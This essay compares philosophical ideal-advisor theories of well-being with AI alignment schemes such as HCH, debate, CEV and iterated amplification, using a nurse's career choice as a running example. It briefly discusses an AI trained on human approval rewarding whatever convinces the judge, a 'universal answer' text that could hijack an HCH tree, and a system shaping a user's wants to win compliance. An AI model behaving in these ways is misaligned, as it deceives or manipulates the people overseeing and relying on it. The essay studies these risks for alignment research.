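# Amplified Human Deliberation as a Way to Construct an Ideal Advisor

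## What philosophers mean by an ideal advisor

In moral philosophy, an ideal advisor is an improved version of a person who has the same initial character and concerns but knows everything relevant to the person's choices and reasons about it without mistakes. Philosophers who use this idea hold that what is good for the actual person is whatever the improved self would advise. Since the 2000s, researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to act as people would want, have proposed similar schemes, in which the right answer to a question is the one a person would give after far better deliberation than any person can carry out. The philosophical idea is much older, and critics have been working on it for decades.

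Philosophers use the idea of an ideal advisor to explain what makes something good for a particular person. They call this her well-being or her non-moral good, and distinguish it from what she morally ought to do. One old answer is that her own desires determine what is good for her. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, attributes the appeal of that answer to despair. On this account, attempts to say what is good without mentioning desire kept failing, so philosophers from Hobbes onward explained the good by what people want instead. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, adds that a real desire theorist must hold that the desire makes the thing good, not just that people tend to want what is good for them.

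### From desire to informed desire

In its simplest form, the theory says that something is good for me if and only if I desire it. This version fails because ignorance can make someone desire what would harm him. In an example from crazy88, co-author of a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, someone wants to drink from a glass of bleach because he thinks it holds water. Ignorance can also keep someone from desiring what would be good for him. Sobel imagines someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to.

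There is nothing wrong with the man's desire for water, but he is mistaken about what is in the glass. The obvious fix is to keep the desire and correct the belief. On this view, something is good for a person if she would desire it under full information, meaning knowledge of every fact relevant to the choice. John Stuart Mill came close to this view with his test of competent judges, to which Sobel traces the approach. On Mill's test, the better of two options for a person is the one she prefers, moral considerations aside, when she is fully acquainted with both.

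Henry Sidgwick considered a fuller version in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874 and later revised. He worried that a person's conduct could change her inclinations so that she came to want her lesser good more than her greater one and died contented, like a pig, without having lived well. To avoid counting such a life as good, Sidgwick wrote, one would have to say that a man's future good on the whole is what he would desire now if he accurately foresaw and could adequately imagine the consequences of every course open to him. The word "now" matters because it means he judges by his present desires, before any of those courses can change them.

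In the passage that crazy88 quotes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), a person's good is the plan he would decide on after careful reflection, having reviewed what carrying out each plan would be like. Murphy (1999) points out that the idealized person in Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) needs only the "established facts", while Sidgwick's needs perfect foresight. On Brandt's view, a desire is rational if it can survive awareness of the truth or would arise from it. He proposed to test desires by repeatedly exposing the person to the facts.

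The economist John Harsanyi (1982) distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences. The preferences they show may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. Their true preferences are the ones they would have with all the relevant facts, the greatest possible care in reasoning and "a state of mind most conducive to rational choice". Harsanyi corrected people's preferences instead of overruling them because he thought that a person's own wants must be the final test of what is good for that person. In his view, saying that someone wants what is bad for him can only mean that the want conflicts with a deeper preference.

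In the most demanding version that Shemmer lists before he comes to the advice theories, the idealized person has full information about all the lives open to her and the capacity to understand it. She has also experienced those lives, and she is instrumentally rational, which means that she takes effective means to her ends. Each condition adds something the others don't provide. Information doesn't help someone who can't understand it, and a person choosing between two films may know all about both and still not know how either would affect her until she has watched it.

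### Copying the idealized self, or taking its advice

The repair still fails, as crazy88 shows with an example. Someone wants to see a film but doesn't know when it starts, so looking up the times would be good for him. But his fully informed counterpart already knows the times and has no desire to look them up, so the repaired theory implies that looking them up does the filmgoer no good.

The same thing happens outside cinemas, wherever an option is worth having because the person is ignorant or limited, such as asking for directions, getting a second opinion, or checking one's sums. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), states the general case in a footnote. A fully informed person presumably wants no further information for himself, since he knows there is none left to get, but more knowledge may be just what his actual self needs.

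Idealization, the change that turns the actual person into the judge, can also produce desires that the actual person has no use for. Shemmer describes an uneducated labourer whose idealized self has learned mathematics, discovered the joy of proving difficult theorems, and wants to work on a hard problem. It is difficult to see what this desire has to do with a good life for the labourer.

In both cases the theory treats the idealized self as a model to copy, so the actual person is meant to want what it wants for itself, even though it is in a different position. If she treats it as an advisor instead, she asks what it would want her to do, given her own situation and limited knowledge. Just as a healthy doctor can prescribe medicine she doesn't need, the idealized cinema-goer can tell the actual one to read the listings, even though he has no use for them himself.

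### Railton's formula

Railton used this second relation to define a person's good. In *Facts and Values*, also from 1986, he identified that good with what the person "would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he considered his present situation from a standpoint where he was "fully and vividly informed" about who he is and the position he is in, and "entirely free of cognitive error or lapses of instrumental rationality".

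In "would want himself to want", the first want belongs to the idealized self and the second to the actual self. Philosophers call a desire about desires a second-order desire, and Murphy notes that of Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton, only Railton uses one. This wording handles the cinema case, because the idealized self does not want to look up the times but wants the actual self to want to. "Or to pursue" extends the advice to action, which helps when the person should act but cannot summon the desire.

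The phrase "his present situation" ties the advice to the person receiving it. In *Moral Realism*, Railton calls the actual person A and the idealized one A+. A+ considers what he would want A to want if he were in A's actual condition, so he has to take A's ignorance and tastes into account.

Being "fully and vividly informed" requires imagination as well as knowledge. A+ has complete information about A's body, psychology, capacities, circumstances and history, and about the laws that govern them. He also has unlimited power to imagine what those facts mean. A smoker can recite the mortality figures without any change in what she wants. The vividness requirement is meant to rule this out, as Sidgwick's requirement of adequate imagination was.

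The last phrase rules out only mistakes of fact and logic and failures to take the means to one's ends. It doesn't specify which ends to have, so it doesn't make the idealized self kind, moral, or wise about what is worth caring about. If the advisor cares about such things, it is because the person already did or because learning the facts led the person to care.

Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is not only homesick but also dehydrated, which is common among tourists and hard to notice in oneself. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and his dehydration worse. Clear fluids would soon make him feel better and would even ease the homesickness. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie won't much enjoy drinking them, but if he were in Lonnie's place, he would still want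 to want them.

In *Moral Realism*, Railton argues that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and surroundings, not because Lonnie-Plus would want them for him. Lonnie-Plus draws on those facts, and they explain his wish. On this version, the advisor is like a perfectly accurate instrument, which detects what is good for Lonnie but doesn't make it good. Sobel's description of full-information theories also supports choosing the fluids, but it gives the advisor a stronger role, in which the idealized person's preferences themselves determine what the options are worth to the actual person.

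Shemmer also points out that Railton's formula does not say on what basis the idealized self should form wishes for the actual one. People want things for others for many reasons. John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but that wish reflects John's own goals and is no evidence of what is good for the neighbour. If an idealized self wanted leisure for itself and a life of hard work for its actual counterpart, we would suspect it of spite before concluding that hard work was good for anyone. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the formula circular, because to be benevolent is to aim at someone's well-being, which the formula was supposed to define.

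Railton himself recognised a related difficulty, that A+ might be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside when he imagines being A. He treated this as a measurement problem, like those that arise whenever asking people about their preferences changes the preferences. He thought it called for caution about what we say is in someone's interest, but not for scepticism about interests.

### The name, and why the idea lasts

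The label comes from Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), which criticizes the theories the label describes. In a review of the paper, Norlin (1995) explains the term by treating the question of what is good for me as the question of what my fully informed self, my "Ideal Advisor", would have me pursue. The advised person is my actual, unimproved self. Norlin adds that "full information" can mean everything there is to know about the options or only everything this person is capable of knowing. Rosati's criticisms target theories of the first kind, and Norlin thinks she might accept one of the second.

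By then, the theories had survived years of counterexamples. Loeb (1995) argues that this is because the theories seem to satisfy two strong intuitions at once, one about motivation and one about knowledge.

The motivational intuition is that a person's good has to connect with something that can move her. Railton writes that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" if that good could fail to engage the person in any way, and Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* starts from this remark. If a theory implied that the best life for someone was one of competitive sailing, although nothing about it attracted her or would attract her however much she learned, most people would say that the theory ignored whose life it was. Fanciullo reports wide agreement that Railton's remark contains some truth, but very little agreement on exactly how to understand it.

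The intuition about knowledge is that informed motives are better than uninformed ones. We all learn this when we look back on things we wanted badly and realize we would never have pursued them had we known what they were.

An ideal advisor seems to satisfy both intuitions, since it starts from the person's own motives and then informs them. But the two can conflict. An advisor that knows more may have less in common with the person it advises, which weakens its claim to express what could motivate her. Loeb concludes that no single theory can do justice to both intuitions and that full-information theories should be abandoned. Philosophers still debate these theories. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) argues against Railton's version, and *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* answers recent critics of the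 wider family.

### The ideal observer is someone else

Roderick Firth's ideal observer (1952), unlike an ideal advisor, judges impartially what is morally right. In *The artificial moral advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu describe it as disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and absolutist. Absolutist here means that its judgments do not vary with the values of whoever is asking. An ideal advisor is meant to be partial to the person it advises. If Lonnie and another sick traveller both need the last bottle of water, Lonnie's advisor can say how much good it would do Lonnie, while the observer would judge who ought to have it. Giubilini and Savulescu propose a hybrid, an AI system that would keep the observer's detachment while working from the user's own principles.

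### Why AI researchers needed one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, explained in a comment on crazy88's post that if a person doesn't know a glass contains bleach, a system with an accurate model of him will correctly predict that he drinks it, but we want the system to bring him water. Designers of AI systems therefore need a standard that corrects for what the person does not know and is definite enough for a machine to compute or approximate. Telling a chess program to play wise and well-informed moves, for example, doesn't tell the programmer how to find them. Yudkowsky thought ideal-advisor theories were more promising, because adding knowledge to a decision process and letting it run for longer at least sounds like a procedure. Such a standard is needed even more when the system is more capable than the person who judges its work. If training rewards the answers she approves of,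 and she cannot tell a sound proof from a plausible bad one, it will reward whichever convinces her. A better standard is what she would say with far more time, knowledge and help. Researchers have proposed to reach it by letting her consult copies of herself, by having two AI systems argue in front of her, or by extrapolating what she would want.

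## How to describe a deliberation scheme as an advisor

Railton described his advisor in a sentence. The AI proposals come as training methods and designs, and it takes some work to see that they describe advisors at all. Six questions bring them into the same form. Who is the idealized person? What does that person gain? How does the deliberation run? What question does it answer? How do several verdicts become one? What is the verdict for? (A verdict is the answer that an idealized deliberation gives.)

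Suppose a 30-year-old nurse asks whether to leave her job for four years of training as a musician. She knows what nursing is like but has little first-hand experience of a musician's life, and the training might change what she cares about. In Railton's version, her advisor is the nurse herself, fully and vividly informed about both options.

Researchers have proposed three other advisors she could use. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano devised HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", in which a person he calls Hugh answers her question with the help of copies of himself, who can consult further copies. In debate, one AI system argues for the music school and another for the hospital, and a person judges which has won. In coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, the standard is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the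 people they wished to be, to the extent that those wishes agree.

| | Railton's advisor | HCH | Debate | CEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the idealized person? | The nurse | Hugh, who may be the nurse or someone else | The judge, who may be the nurse or someone else | Everyone, including the nurse |
| What does that person gain? | Complete and vivid information, and freedom from errors of fact and logic | Copies of himself to consult | The arguments of two AI systems | Knowledge, speed of thought, and growth towards the person they wish to be |
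| How does the deliberation run? | One mind considers the nurse's situation; Railton gives no procedure | Hugh puts questions to copies, who can do the same | The systems argue, then the judge decides | An AI system works out how people's wishes would develop |
| What question does it answer? | What would I want my actual self to want, or to pursue? | Any question that someone puts to Hugh | Which side has won? | What would we want? |
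| How do several verdicts become one? | There is only one | Hugh combines the copies' answers | The judge picks a side | Only the wishes that agree count |
| What is the verdict for? | Defining her good | Setting a target for training | Training the AI systems | Finding out what sort of superintelligence to build |

In HCH and debate, the idealized person may be a stranger to the nurse, and will often be the overseer, the person whose judgments train the AI system. HCH comes close to an ideal advisor in the philosophers' sense if the nurse takes Hugh's place, but if an overseer does, it is more like a careers office with a very large staff. CEV covers all of humanity, but crazy88 and a co-author argue that working out what humanity would want may first require working out what individuals would want. They call the individual version Personal CEV and compare it with ideal advisors.

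There are also two ways to improve a person. One can stipulate the improvements, such as perfect logic or infinite speed of thought, and ask what someone with those powers would say. Or one can start from the actual person and ask what she would be like after some changes or experiences. crazy88 and the co-author call the second way extrapolation and note that an extrapolated person need not be ideal in any respect. For example, the nurse after a year of talking to musicians is an extrapolated nurse, and she may still be wrong about many things. CEV uses extrapolation, whereas HCH uses unaltered copies of Hugh and improves his working conditions.

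Choosing the improvements is itself a substantive judgement. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues that the usual requirements, such as full information and calm reflection, are themselves preferences about preferences, and that people can reject them. Some people feel that the more emotional parts of life reveal their true wishes. If the nurse thinks she knows her own mind best on stage with her heart pounding, an advisor who reasons calmly at a desk overrides that view.

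The wording of the question also matters, because "Will she enjoy it?" and "Should she go?" can have different answers. And a deliberator might ignore the question. The alignment researcher Joe Collman argued that a judge in a debate who cares about doing the most good will favour whatever information is most valuable to the world, which will rarely be an answer to the question asked. *Epistemology of HCH*, a post on the different ways researchers use Christiano's idea, extends the argument to Hugh without endorsing it. If Hugh is a thorough altruist, he may respond to the nurse's question about music school with a cure for a cancer instead of an answer.

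### Three uses for a verdict

Suppose the deliberation is over and the verdict is that she should go. What that tells her depends on the sixth question.

The verdict has a constitutive role if it makes the training good for her, so that there is no further fact about her good for it to get wrong. It has an evidential role if it is fallible evidence of what is good for her, like a second opinion from an excellent doctor. It is a training target if developers train an AI system to give or approximate that answer. Nobody has to produce the verdict for it to be a training target. For example, nobody runs the whole tree in iterated amplification, the training method that approximates HCH. Developers repeatedly train a model to imitate a person who has the previous model's help.

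A developer who uses the verdict of Hugh's tree as a training target still has to explain why it is a good one. The reason could be that the verdict makes the answer right, that it is good evidence of the right answer, or at least that nobody has better supervision to offer. Railton's advisor is also hard to classify. The table follows his formula, which gives the verdict a constitutive role, but his discussion of Lonnie gives it a role closer to an evidential one.

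AI researchers have considered informed preferences as a target for some time. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes a system that does what I would want it to do if I were rational and informed. The paper turns to this option after criticising revealed preferences, the ones people show in their behaviour, because some are malicious and others have adapted to hardship. Amartya Sen remarked that people with few opportunities and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than the fortunate would.

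Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call informed preferences a partial solution. They work when a person's preferences change because she learns something. If the nurse discovers that she hates performing, a system can aim at what she would have wanted had she known. But people also change their values deliberately, for instance by practising an art in order to appreciate it better, which is roughly what a music student does. At 34 she may care about things she doesn't care about at 30. Neither set of preferences may be better informed than the other, so the rule "do what she would want if informed" doesn't determine which set the system should serve.

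The same problem arises in the feedback that developers train on. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses what to do when people's moral preferences shift over time. It suggests that one could argue for following the preferences people hold when they deliberate over all the information in front of them, and discounting other shifts as noise. That requires knowing why a preference changed, and the paper concludes that researchers still lack methods for finding out.

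### Saying what value is, and finding it out

crazy88 and the co-author use the difference between the first two roles to defend CEV. Because ideal-advisor theorists typically want to say what value is, the two argue, their theories have to give an unambiguous and plausible answer in every case. One absurd implication counts heavily against it. Personal CEV is a technique for helping an AI system to learn what is of value to someone, with reasonable but imperfect accuracy, so that this first system can determine what sort of superintelligence to create. A technique can survive some wrong answers. So certain objections will threaten ideal-advisor theories and miss CEV, and others will do the reverse.

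They apply the distinction to a model in which several simulated versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, vote and trade with one another. No simulated version of the nurse has lived every life open to her, so each may misjudge the lives it has not lived. They concede that this might be fatal to a theory of value, but a technique could still work if the versions together know enough to produce a good outcome.

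One reader replied in the comments that a theory of value doesn't have to be unambiguous, because a theory should be no more precise than its subject. Heaps are vague, for example, so we should distrust a theory of heaps that gives an exact yes or no for every pile of sand. On this view, certain procedures for finding out what is valuable do need a definite output.

The reply seems right about precision. If the two lives are close, there may be no fact about which would be better for the nurse. A theory can stop there, but an AI system that she consults has to tell her something, even if only that neither life is clearly better. But the reply doesn't address the demand for plausibility. A theory that clearly recommends a miserable life has a serious problem, however vague it is elsewhere.

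Mistakes can still be serious when the advisor's role is evidential. Tarleton (2010), quoted in crazy88's post, explains that CEV is intended to have our volition "extrapolated once and acted on". A patient who gets bad advice from one doctor can usually see another, but humanity would not have that option if the first verdict had already shaped a superintelligence.

### Three readings of HCH

HCH is harder to place than CEV, because researchers use it for several purposes at once. *Epistemology of HCH* separates three readings.

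Christiano introduced HCH as the best available way to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment" about a question, and on the first reading it is a definition of that. He had earlier defined his "considered judgment" in a similar way, as what he would say after a few days of work with all the normal tools and an oracle that immediately gives his considered judgment on any other question he asks. We can test such a definition against our intuitions but not against observed cases, because no one has ever had an enlightened judgment of this kind. For example, an enlightened judgment should draw on many perspectives and shouldn't change unless new information comes in. Collman's argument is a test of this sort, since we also expect an enlightened judgment about a question to answer that question.

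The definition makes the tree's output Hugh's enlightened judgment, but it doesn't make that output good for the nurse, even if she is Hugh. This reading is therefore different from a constitutive role, though it is easy to confuse them. The post treats enlightened judgment as a proxy for what we truly want, and looks for the most useful definition without claiming to find the one true account.

On the second reading, HCH is nearly an alignment scheme. We assume that the tree gives the answers we want, and the remaining questions are how closely a real system could approximate it and what that would require. CEV helps little with these questions because it defines a target but not a way to build it, whereas HCH at least provides a structure to copy. The research organisation Ought built small versions with real people. In one experiment, participants evaluated claims about a film review while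 seeing only a single step of the argument. Results like these are evidence about how much such a tree can do, but they can't show that its advice would be good for anyone.

The third reading treats HCH as a model of computation, comparable to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Hugh is a component, and the question is which problems a tree of such components can solve. Abram Demski compared HCH in this way with logical induction, a formal method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and found no reason to expect HCH to share logical induction's guarantees of rationality by default. This reading is hard to formalise because Hugh is a person. Arguments about the tree assume that he is cooperative, intelligent and reasonable, and *Epistemology of HCH* points out that formalising those words is about as hard as formalising good judgment.

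Most philosophical objections to ideal advisors apply to the first reading. Neither a proof about what the tree can compute nor a successful experiment with film reviews answers those objections.

### Why idealize at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch raised an objection that applies to a verdict in the constitutive role before anyone has looked at what the verdict says. Sobel sets it out in order to answer it. The argument goes roughly like this:

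1. Ideal-advisor theorists don't let a person's actual desires settle what is good for her. They improve her first, and the improvement needs a reason.
2. In other cases we have a perfectly good reason. Someone who wants to know the time charges the battery of his watch and has the mechanism cleaned, because a watch in good condition tracks the time better.
3. This works only because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the reading made it three o'clock, then whatever the watch read would be correct, and a flat battery would do no harm.
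4. On a constitutive theory the verdict makes something good, so there is no independent good for an improved judge to track.
5. The theorist must therefore treat the verdict as a reading of some independent good, which means giving up the theory, or else find another reason to idealize.

Enoch looked for another reason to idealize and rejected most of the candidates. Idealized theories give more plausible answers than unidealized ones, but he thought this wasn't enough to support a theory, since one could devise many theories that fit the same answers. We also trust our desires more once we have imagined the options properly. He thought we do this because we implicitly believe that imagining things properly helps us detect values that are there anyway.

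Enoch concedes that his argument does not count against revisionary theories, which hold that ordinary thinking about value is confused and propose a replacement that keeps what is worth keeping. Sobel replies that this exception narrows the conclusion considerably, because Railton, Brandt and others offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

Sobel's own answer is that Enoch overlooked the obvious reason for giving the advisor information, which is to give her an accurate idea of what the options would be like. She does have an independent fact to track, but it is what the option is like, not how good it is. He compares this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. These steps help her taste each flavour accurately. The testers don't need a view about which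 flavour she ought to prefer, and they can run the test blind.

For example, the nurse may want a musician's life while picturing concerts and applause. If she would lose that wish once she grasped what it is like to practise scales alone for hours, then in one sense she only ever wanted the life she had imagined. Sobel argues that an informed desire is more genuinely for its object, and that someone who thinks desires make things good has every reason to prefer informed ones.

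Enoch also claimed that anyone who bases a person's good on her desires should start from her actual desires, because the view's whole appeal is that it connects her good to her as she is. Sobel finds this unconvincing. People ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse to ask because the desires one would form after hearing the answer were alien to oneself.

Enoch did not accept the reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey has argued in a talk that both critics and defenders overlook that idealization can serve very different purposes in a theory of this kind. He thinks that theories which base the good on our attitudes must idealize those attitudes, though not in the usual way.

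Sobel's answer seems to work for the case it was built for, but he acknowledges that an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it can't guarantee an accurate forecast of the options. Railton's advisor gets complete and vivid information, so the rationale fits if such information is possible. It fits HCH less well. A thousand copies of Hugh may reason better than one, but if none of them has any idea what an audition is like, it is unclear whether they would forecast it better. And when CEV makes people "more the people we wished we were", it changes the person whose wants are in question. Anyone who gives that change a constitutive role would need a reason other than Sobel's.

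### Evidence of what?

Enoch's objection is not a problem for someone who uses the verdict as evidence. She improves the deliberation for the same reason Enoch charges his watch, which is to get a more accurate reading. But the owner of a watch can say what it measures and check it against other clocks, and she may not be able to do the same for the deliberation.

One could say that Hugh's verdict is evidence of what Railton's advisor would say. The tree is then a practical substitute for an advisor that nobody can build, but if that advisor's wishes are supposed to make things good, Enoch's objection applies to the advisor. Alternatively, one could say that some things are good for the nurse whatever anyone would want on reflection. This answers Enoch's objection, but it requires some reason to think that more deliberation helps Hugh identify those things, since it might just give him a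 more elaborate defence of what he already thought.

On matters of fact, the demand is easy to meet in principle. *Position* (2026) observes that people say they want accurate AI systems, yet rate answers more favourably when they feel right given their existing beliefs. According to the paper, asking people what they would prefer if a belief turned out to be false is only a partial improvement, because it makes accuracy depend on preference when it should depend on reality. Neither the nurse's informed preferences nor Hugh's should settle whether orchestras are hiring.

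The nurse's wishes are different, because she may not form them until someone asks. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to guide people through a reflective dialogue about how an AI system should act. It builds on research suggesting that in new contexts people form their preferences while they reflect, drawing on values that were latent before. If so, reflection is useful, but it also helps form the preferences it is meant to measure. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that if alignment only means satisfying the preferences people express, it can't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that gets their compliance by shaping what they want. If a system talked the nurse into music, her enthusiasm wouldn't be independent evidence for its advice, because the system would have helped produce it.

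Other critics doubt that idealized deliberation has any special authority. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) objects that supporters of CEV give the extrapolated volition precedence whether they regard it as a concrete target or an unreachable limit, as if each approximation gave a clearer view of something "true and deep". *Positive Alignment* (2026) also aims at human flourishing, but does not assume that flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. Neither point proves that there is nothing to find, but someone who calls a verdict evidence can't just assume that there is something to find.

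A more modest answer is that the verdict is evidence of what the nurse's present concerns favour, given the facts. Other people could notice errors in parts of this claim. It doesn't establish what is good for her, but she may not have been asking for that.

### When an objection carries over

This suggests a test for whether an objection to ideal advisors also applies to a deliberation scheme. The objection's premises must be true of the scheme, and its conclusion must show that the scheme's verdict can't serve the purpose people use it for.

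One simple objection is that an advisor who lacks a relevant fact can give bad advice. Suppose that the music school is about to run out of money and will close within a year. The objection doesn't apply to Railton's advisor, who knows everything relevant, including the state of the school's accounts, but it does apply to HCH. If Hugh doesn't know about the money and has no way to find out, no copy of him does either, and the tree may well tell the nurse to go.

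Whether that matters depends on how the verdict is used. If the verdict makes the training good for the nurse, we would have to say that it was good for her to give up her job for a school that was about to close. If the verdict is evidence, it is weaker evidence than it seemed, and Hugh should be able to phone the school. If a system is trained to match the verdict, it will repeat the mistake. That might be tolerable if the nurse can phone the school herself before she resigns, but much less so if the system acts on the verdict once, for everybody.

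## Building the advisor from copies of one person who consult each other

*Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes giving Hugh a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Christiano published the idea in January 2016 and later reposted it under his username. More copies of Hugh can give the nurse's question far more thought than he could alone, but they can't find out that a music school is about to close.

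This sounds circular, but we can build it up from the bottom. At depth 0, Hugh answers alone. At depth 1, he answers with access to depth-0 copies, and at depth *n* with access to the depth *n* − 1 system. If H(*q*, *f*) is the answer Hugh gives to question *q* when he can consult *f*, then:

HCH₀(*q*) = H(*q*, nobody)

HCHₙ(*q*) = H(*q*, HCHₙ₋₁)

Strictly, HCH has no limit on depth. The definition doesn't specify who Hugh is or how long each copy has to think, so Rafael Harth, a commenter on the post, describes HCH as a family of schemes, one for each choice of person and thinking time.

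### The nurse's question, two levels down

Suppose the nurse puts her question to a depth-2 system. With invented figures, the work might look like this:

- Should she leave her job for four years of musical training?
  - Can she afford it? *Almost. She would be $8,000 short.*
    - What would the four years cost? *$80,000.*
    - What could she earn from weekend shifts in that time? *$72,000.*
  - Would she make a living from music afterwards? *She has about a one in five chance.*
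    - How many of the school's graduates do? *One in five.*
    - How does she compare with the other entrants? *She is about average.*
  - Could she go back to nursing? *Yes, easily.*
    - Would she have to retrain? *Not if she keeps up the weekend shifts.*
    - Will hospitals still need nurses? *Yes.*

Questions are passed down the list, and the answers are passed back up. Six copies of Hugh answer the innermost questions alone. Three more each combine two of those answers into one, and the Hugh at the top reads only their three replies. He can ask his questions one at a time, so if he had first learned that she would be $60,000 short, he might have asked about scholarships next.

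Hugh still has to decide whether a one in five chance is worth four years and her savings, because none of the subanswers settles that. Christiano and two co-authors make the same point about choosing between two designs for a city's transport system, where someone has to weigh cost against convenience and risk. Hugh's values therefore affect the verdict wherever a copy combines answers, and they may differ from the nurse's if he is someone else.

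### Why the questions have to get smaller

Richard_Kennaway, another commenter, asked how the process stops. If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, then a perfect copy of Hugh will also ask the machine, and nobody does any work. Vaniver replied that Hugh should answer whatever he can, break up whatever is too complicated, and ask only about the pieces. Hugh can also include a count of how many times he and his copies have already divided the question, and a copy who is stuck can report that.

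The size of the questions also determines whether HCH has a definite answer. With no limit on depth, there is no bottom level to start from, and the definition requires only consistency: HCH is any *f* for which *f*(*q*) = H(*q*, *f*) for every question *q*. Many systems can meet that condition. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged and repeats the reply, a machine that always answers "yes" is consistent, and so is one that always answers "no".

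A commenter called cousin_it described a worse case, involving a text so persuasive that anyone who reads it repeats it word for word, whatever the question was. If HCH returns this "universal answer" to everything, then when Hugh consults HCH about part of a question, he reads the text and gives it as his own answer. HCH has correctly predicted what Hugh would say with its help, so it still meets its definition.

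Christiano agreed that HCH is not uniquely defined unless the queries are "well-founded", meaning that every chain of subquestions ends. He added that if there is a bad solution, someone has to do the work of ruling it out. Making each subquestion smaller than the question it came from rules out some bad solutions. Hugh answers the smallest questions unaided, those answers determine the answers to slightly larger ones, and so on up to the nurse's question, so every text must have a source other than itself. A limit on depth has the same effect. Neither measure would stop a copy from thinking up a persuasive bad argument on its own and passing it upwards.

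### Strong HCH and the versions one could train

In the plain version, each consultation consists of one question and one answer. If the top Hugh wonders whether "making a living" includes teaching, he has to start again with a fresh copy. Christiano later proposed strong HCH, which allows follow-up messages to the same copy. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes these conversations and also pointers, which are labels that stand for content a copy doesn't have to read. In Ought's example, a copy that has to multiply 300 by 5019 sees only "#1 * #2". It can open the labels, or leave them closed and ask another copy whether #1 equals 1. With pointers, a tree of copies can sort a list of a million items even though no copy has time to read the whole list. A message can also contain a pointer to a copy, so Hugh can refer one copy to another that worked out the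 nurse's budget.

Nobody has a perfect imitation of Hugh, so these are ideals. Christiano's post also defines versions that developers could approach with real systems:

- HCHᴾ is a prediction algorithm P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- max-HCHᴬ is what a reinforcement learning algorithm A (one that learns by trying to earn a high score) produces when the score comes from a person who has consulted max-HCHᴬ.
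- HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ replaces the algorithm with a market whose participants predict what the person will say.

HCHᴾ differs from P's prediction of ideal HCH. Its predictions will generally be worse, but it is easier to implement because developers can compare its predictions with what a real person says after using the current system. Nobody can supply ideal HCH's answers for such a comparison.

None of these versions can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it, and Christiano did not know whether they could match it. He also thought that the more guarded the person is about what the system tells her, the less the system can do, but the more likely it is to reflect her interests.

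### A billion days of thought, one day at a time

To get a sense of what HCH could do with limited resources, cousin_it proposed a tree of ten levels in which each person has one day and can ask the next level ten questions. There is one Hugh at the top, ten below him, a hundred below them, and so on down to a billion at the bottom. Together they do 1,111,111,111 person-days of work, or about three million person-years. If every copy sends out all ten questions at once and waits for the replies, the whole process takes at most ten days.

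Christiano guessed that a tree of this size, with pointers, could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity". He said it was hard to know and that most people weren't so optimistic. cousin_it pointed out that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what people at the different levels would do all day.

For some tasks, this tree may be as good as one Hugh who thinks for three million years. If the nurse wanted to compare forty music schools on twelve points each, one person could make the 480 checks one after another, or 480 copies could make one each. Little would be lost when the copies reported back.

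Learning physics is different, because after five years a student sees connections that she lacked the concepts to ask about on the first day. Every copy in the tree starts the day as the same Hugh, and he can use what the others have learned only if they can write it down in a form he can absorb before evening. Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Ought's taxonomy also describes a chain, in which each worker has 15 minutes and leaves notes for the next. This is closer to a long life, though with no memory except the notes. Still, the copies at least remain Hugh, whereas a real person who thought alone for three million years might go mad or stop caring about the nurse.

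Someone who wants a training target doesn't need the equivalence, as long as the tree gives better answers than the overseer could give by herself. The equivalence matters more to someone who uses the tree to define enlightened judgment, because much of what we mean by "enlightened" is having been changed by long thought.

### What happens to mistakes

A large tree also gives Hugh many chances to be wrong. Suppose a verdict depends on 100 subanswers all being right, and each is right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

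Asking three copies each question and taking the majority answer reduces errors to the extent that the copies err independently. If their errors are fully independent, at least two of the three are right 99.97% of the time, so the chance of getting all 100 answers right rises from 37% to 97%, for three times the work. But copies of one person have had the same education and have the same blind spots. If half of each copy's errors are ones that every copy would make, the chance rises to only about 60%. If all of them are, it stays at 37%.

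Different people are more likely to make independent errors, but their combined verdict is no longer one person's considered view. The copies could also approach the same question from different angles, or check one another's work. Real trees will often tolerate errors better than this example does, because a combining copy may notice that one reply makes no sense. But Ought points out that the chance that at least one call will fail rises with the number of calls, so a scheme that amplifies ability has to amplify reliability as well. Voting further down the tree also can't help if the Hugh at the top misreads the replies.

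### Training a model without building the tree

Iterated amplification is meant to get the benefit of the tree without a billion people. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call the model in training X, and write Amplify(X), with the person as a superscript, for a person who answers questions with the help of several copies of X. Four processes run at the same time:

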